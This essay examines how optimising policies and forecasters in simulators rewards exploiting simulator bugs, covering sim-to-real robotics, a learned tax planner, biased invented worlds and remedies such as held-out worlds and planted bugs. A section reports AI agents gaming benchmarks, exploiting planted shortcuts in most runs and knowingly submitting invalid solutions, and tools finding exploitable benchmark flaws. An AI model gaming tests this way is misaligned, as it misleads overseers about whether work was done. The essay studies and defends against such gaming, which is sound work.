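Suppose the toy company's simulator has a bug. It counts an action as harmful only after the reviewer approves it, and it discards any action still awaiting a decision at the end of the year. A reviewer that never decides anything would show no catastrophes in 10,000 runs, or in 10,000 more with fresh seeds. In a real company, staff would soon get tired of waiting and bypass the reviewer, which would bring the risk back to 9.5%.

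A few such policies can take all the top places. If the company tests 1,000 reviewers, of which 995 have true risks between 0.5% and 1% and five exploit the bug, the five useless reviewers will rank highest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses this problem by treating a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, choosing a high score still tends to help a little. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme successes, a higher score among the top scorers goes with a worse result. Random variation between runs usually causes the milder kind of error, but a bug can raise a score by more than any real improvement would.

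Researchers have run into such bugs for decades. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases from programs that repeatedly vary a design and keep the versions that score best. In 1997, one such program was supposed to find a gentle way to stop aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced a braking force so large that it overflowed the number storing it, so the simulator sometimes recorded no force at all and gave a perfect score. Another program, used to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon, put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the program then produced a solution that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

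Robotics researchers have a formal name for part of this problem. In Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, the simulation optimisation bias is

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Here θ is a policy, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average score in n simulators with randomly drawn settings, such as friction. J(θ) is its average score over all the settings that could be drawn. Each maximum is over all policies. The bias can't be negative, because the policy that does best in the n simulators scores at least as well there as the policy that is best overall. A policy tuned in simulation will therefore look too good on average.

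The formula has the same structure as the 100-policy example, except that settings are drawn at random instead of runs. The bias shrinks as n grows. But the formula only compares simulators of the same kind. If they all lack the same piece of physics, both terms contain the error and the formula doesn't detect it. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the real system lies within the range of the simulated ones, which nobody can guarantee.

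The researchers tested policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Policies trained with a single set of simulator settings solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball, out of 40 per policy, and in none of the ten with the pole. Most of the policies trained on randomised settings worked on the real machines without further training. The gap between simulation and reality was larger for the pole, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear.

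A simulator's error can also invalidate a whole competition. In Habitat, a simulator for robot navigation, a robot that hit a wall would slide along it, whereas a real robot stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that navigation programs had learned to use this sliding to take short cuts through walls. They scanned a laboratory to make a matching simulation, then ran nine programs in both. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success with the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

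With sliding turned off, the correlation rose to 0.844. That figure may be somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine programs. But they had good reason to make the change, and they could measure its effect because they had tested a real robot for 40.5 hours. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even worse case, in which scores on a simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance. The correlation was 0.895 for a simulation designed to match the real conditions.

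### Taxes learned in a simulated economy

Oversight policies are more like taxes than robot controllers, because the people they apply to will look for ways around them. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) simulated this by training a tax planner and its taxpayers at the same time. The taxpayers gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses, while the planner adjusts tax rates to improve a measure of social welfare. In a world with four taxpayers, the product of equality and productivity was 12% higher under the learned tax than under a leading formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

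The taxpayers learned to move income between years to pay less tax. The planner's measured advantage includes the effect of this avoidance, so the result is more credible than one based on taxpayers who never adapt. An oversight policy should also be tested against simulated AI developers who can learn to evade it.

However, the best tax depended on the map. In one set of worlds, water separated a rich half from a poor half. Under one of the two welfare measures, the planner taxed fairly high incomes less than low ones when the two most skilled builders lived in the rich half, and more when they didn't. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that their method adapts well. But it also means a government would have to know which map its country resembles before choosing between opposite policies.

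An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested its learned tax on people playing the game for real money. The learned tax had beaten the Saez formula by 16% with AI taxpayers, but the two did about equally well on the same measure with people, although the learned tax did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The researchers had to remove trading, because people found every interface too hard to use, and lower the tax brackets to a third of their original levels, because people earned less. Some players blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners. The researchers also used one fixed tax schedule instead of a planner that kept adjusting the rates, so we can't tell how much of the lost advantage came from tuning to the simulator.

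The 2021 paper says its results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". It also warns that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and present the result as the neutral output of an AI system.

### AI agents that exploit their tests

The older programs found bugs by trial and error, but a capable AI agent can read a test's code or instructions and work out how to get a high score without doing the task. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its experiments were unlikely to capture this kind of deliberate gaming because its models were too weak, and warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

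*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading AI agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, which the agents exploited in 57.1% of runs. Instructions that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted solutions they had recognised as invalid. Exploiting shortcuts is a different problem from behaving better when an agent recognises a test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) separates the two by never mentioning evaluation or oversight to its agents, which come across weaknesses in the tasks as they work.

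Tests can also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that searches tests of AI agents for flaws. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Repeatedly attacking and repairing four of the better-designed benchmarks reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10%. The repairs stop the attacks that BenchJack found, but a stronger attacker might find others.

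A company that asks an AI system to find the safest oversight policy in a simulator should therefore expect some of the answers to exploit flaws in the simulator. The company can test for this by planting a harmless bug and checking whether the search uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this in text games, so that a program can count each exploit without judging the agent's intent. If the search finds the planted bug, it may also have found others that nobody knows about. Missing the planted bug is only weak reassurance, because other bugs may be easier to find.

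### Forecasters trained on synthetic worlds

Training on a simulator does not always make a forecaster worse in reality. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tests a way to predict how much stock will arrive at warehouses after a retailer changes its ordering policy. Past data came from the old policies, so the researchers ran the new policy in a simulator that replayed real demand, prices and delivery times, and trained a forecaster on the results. For comparison, they trained the same type of forecaster on the old real data.

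For forecasts two weeks ahead, the average errors were:

| Deployment | Trained in the simulator | Trained on old real data |
|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 products, one year | 11.7% | 14.8% |
| About 100,000 products, three months | 15.3% | 27.8% |

The first difference could be due to chance, but the simulator-trained forecaster had the lower error at every horizon in both deployments, even though the simulator was inaccurate in places. In the first deployment, for instance, real orders for individual products tended to be about 70% of simulated orders.

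The simulator had several advantages that a simulation of AI catastrophe would lack. The ordering policy was a computer program, so the researchers could run it instead of guessing how people would behave. Stock also follows simple accounting rules. Once real deliveries arrived, the researchers used them to correct the forecasts, which in the best case lowered the error from 9.4% to 6.9%.

Other researchers train forecasters on many different invented worlds. *The Simulacrum* (2026) calls the choice of these worlds "world design" and treats it as a version of the randomisation used in robotics. A wide range of worlds makes it harder for a forecaster to rely on the quirks of any one of them, but the designers still decide what the range includes.

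### Learning the author's habits

A forecaster can also do well without finding any bug, by learning what usually happens in one author's worlds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment in which simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an animal could get every answer right by eating every other object, and the best performers ignored nearly everything they could sense. Randomising the order solved the problem.

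Someone who builds worlds to test judgment about AI disasters may leave similar clues. Suppose one builder mentions a stolen password in a report only when it will matter later, as a novelist might, and disaster follows 30% of the reports that mention one. A forecaster who notices this will say 30% each time and be perfectly calibrated. In another builder's worlds, stolen passwords are a routine nuisance and disaster follows 2% of the time, so the same forecast will be too high by a factor of fifteen.

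Authors also tend to make disasters in general too common. A world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull exercise, and a builder with a limited budget will want enough catastrophes to count. If disaster strikes in a fifth of an author's worlds, forecasters will learn to start from 20%, which is sensible in the exercise but far too high for a real risk of 1 in 1,000.

Forecasters can also learn from the rules for choosing questions. CivWorldBench leaves out very rare events, but Li and colleagues avoid this problem by stating each event's usual rate. Without the rates, experienced forecasters could have improved their scores just by learning to avoid very low probabilities, which would make them badly overestimate the chances of rare events.

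ForecastBench-Sim uses one set of game rules, computer players that follow fixed rules, and ten templates for yes-or-no questions. Lee and colleagues caution that skill measured there may not carry over to worlds with opponents who adapt as people do. Merrill and colleagues point out that models can succeed by extrapolating genuine regularities in the games. Whether this should count as good judgment depends on the purpose of the test. Learning how a new world works is a valuable skill, but a forecaster who already knows that treasuries in Freeciv usually collapse hasn't shown it. Organisers could distinguish learning from prior knowledge by giving every forecaster the rules and typical outcomes in advance, as Li and colleagues did for one model, and then asking about worlds with different rules.

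### Choosing a simulator to suit the conclusion

A sponsor can tune the result by choosing the simulator, without changing any policy or forecaster. Companies A and B from the previous section had identical records of catastrophe, but the reviewer was useful only at A. A firm that sells reviewers could commission a simulation of a company like A, and a company that wants to avoid buying one could commission a simulation of a company like B. Neither sponsor would need to lie, because both simulations would match the evidence.

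The sponsor could also try several simulators and publish only one that favours its policy. If each of ten defensible simulators has a one-in-four chance of favouring the policy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 94%. Readers who see only the published simulator can't detect this selection, however carefully they check the code. A sponsor should register its choice of simulator before seeing any results and publish the results from every simulator it tried. Letting critics of the policy choose one of the simulators would be even better.

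### The cost and limits of each remedy

Testing on fresh seeds is easy and corrects for luck, but the toy company's reviewer that never decides anything would pass every time. The test also works only if the company doesn't use the results to choose again. If it keeps rejecting policies until one does well on the fresh runs, those runs become part of the search and no longer correct for luck.

Randomising the simulator's settings takes more computing, because a policy has to be run in many versions of the world. The method that Muratore and colleagues propose multiplies the computing further by training several comparison policies in each round. A policy that works in every version may also do less well in the most likely one. And randomisation only tests assumptions that the simulator has settings for. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott,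 Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) used the AI Economist's methods to design pandemic policies, which still performed well when the simulator's infection rates were too high or too low. But the simulation also assumed that US states accept more unemployment to save lives when federal subsidies rise, and varying the infection rate doesn't test that assumption.

Held-out worlds by other authors are the best protection against learning one author's habits. They also often reveal bugs, since another team is unlikely to make the same ones. But each world takes a lot of work to build, and once the organisers have reported scores from it, they need a new one for the next test. Secrecy of the kind Ground Truth imposed is necessary but not enough, since participants who work on the same worlds for several rounds will learn how they behave. New authors may also share the old authors' mistaken beliefs,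 for example about how governments respond to a crisis, and then every world will contain the same error.

If a company limits its search to ten policies instead of 100, luck will inflate the winner's score less, and the company is less likely to come across a policy that exploits a bug in the simulator. But if only one of the 100 policies works, ten chosen at random have a nine-in-ten chance of leaving it out. Companies should limit search most strictly when they have the least evidence that the simulator is accurate. They should also limit how often anyone can see scores from the held-out worlds, because each score reveals something about those worlds.

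Finally, researchers should report the gap in performance between familiar and held-out worlds. Suppose a policy lowers the annual risk by 0.7 percentage points in the worlds used to design it and by an average of 0.2 points in four held-out worlds. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.4 points across worlds, the held-out average has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the policy may not work at all. With 16 held-out worlds, the standard error would be 0.1 points.

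A policy may do worse in the held-out worlds because they are harder, rather than because it was tuned to the other worlds. Researchers can check by testing a simple policy that nobody tuned, such as reviewing every tenth action, in both sets of worlds. If its effect falls just as much in the held-out worlds, their difficulty explains the gap. A policy that does equally well in both sets may still fail in reality, because the held-out worlds are simulations too.

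### Tests in the real world are gamed too

Defenders of simulated worlds can reply that people also game real tests. Schools teach to the exam, and Goodhart's original example came from central banking. A simulated test may be easier to protect from gaming, because its organisers can replace the questions whenever they like.

This is a good reason not to hold simulated tests to an impossible standard. But in many real settings, an outcome eventually occurs that neither the person being tested nor the organiser controls. The navigation programs that slid along simulated walls failed when the robot hit a real one. Amazon's forecasters could use real deliveries to correct their errors after four weeks. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses real results to adjust the range of simulated settings, which is possible only when such results exist.

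Without real outcomes to correct the scores, a method that exploits the simulator keeps its high rank. Other people copy it for that reason, and builders who want their simulators to look credible may adjust them until the respected methods do well. The errors then become harder to notice, because the simulator and the methods that score well on it are consistent with each other.

Rare disasters give people so little feedback that even a real record can wrongly reassure them. If the toy company adopts the reviewer that never decides anything, and its staff bypass it, the company still has a 37% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. The company could discover the reviewer's failure within days by planting harmful actions, but no such test exists for a government's response to an AI system that has escaped control.
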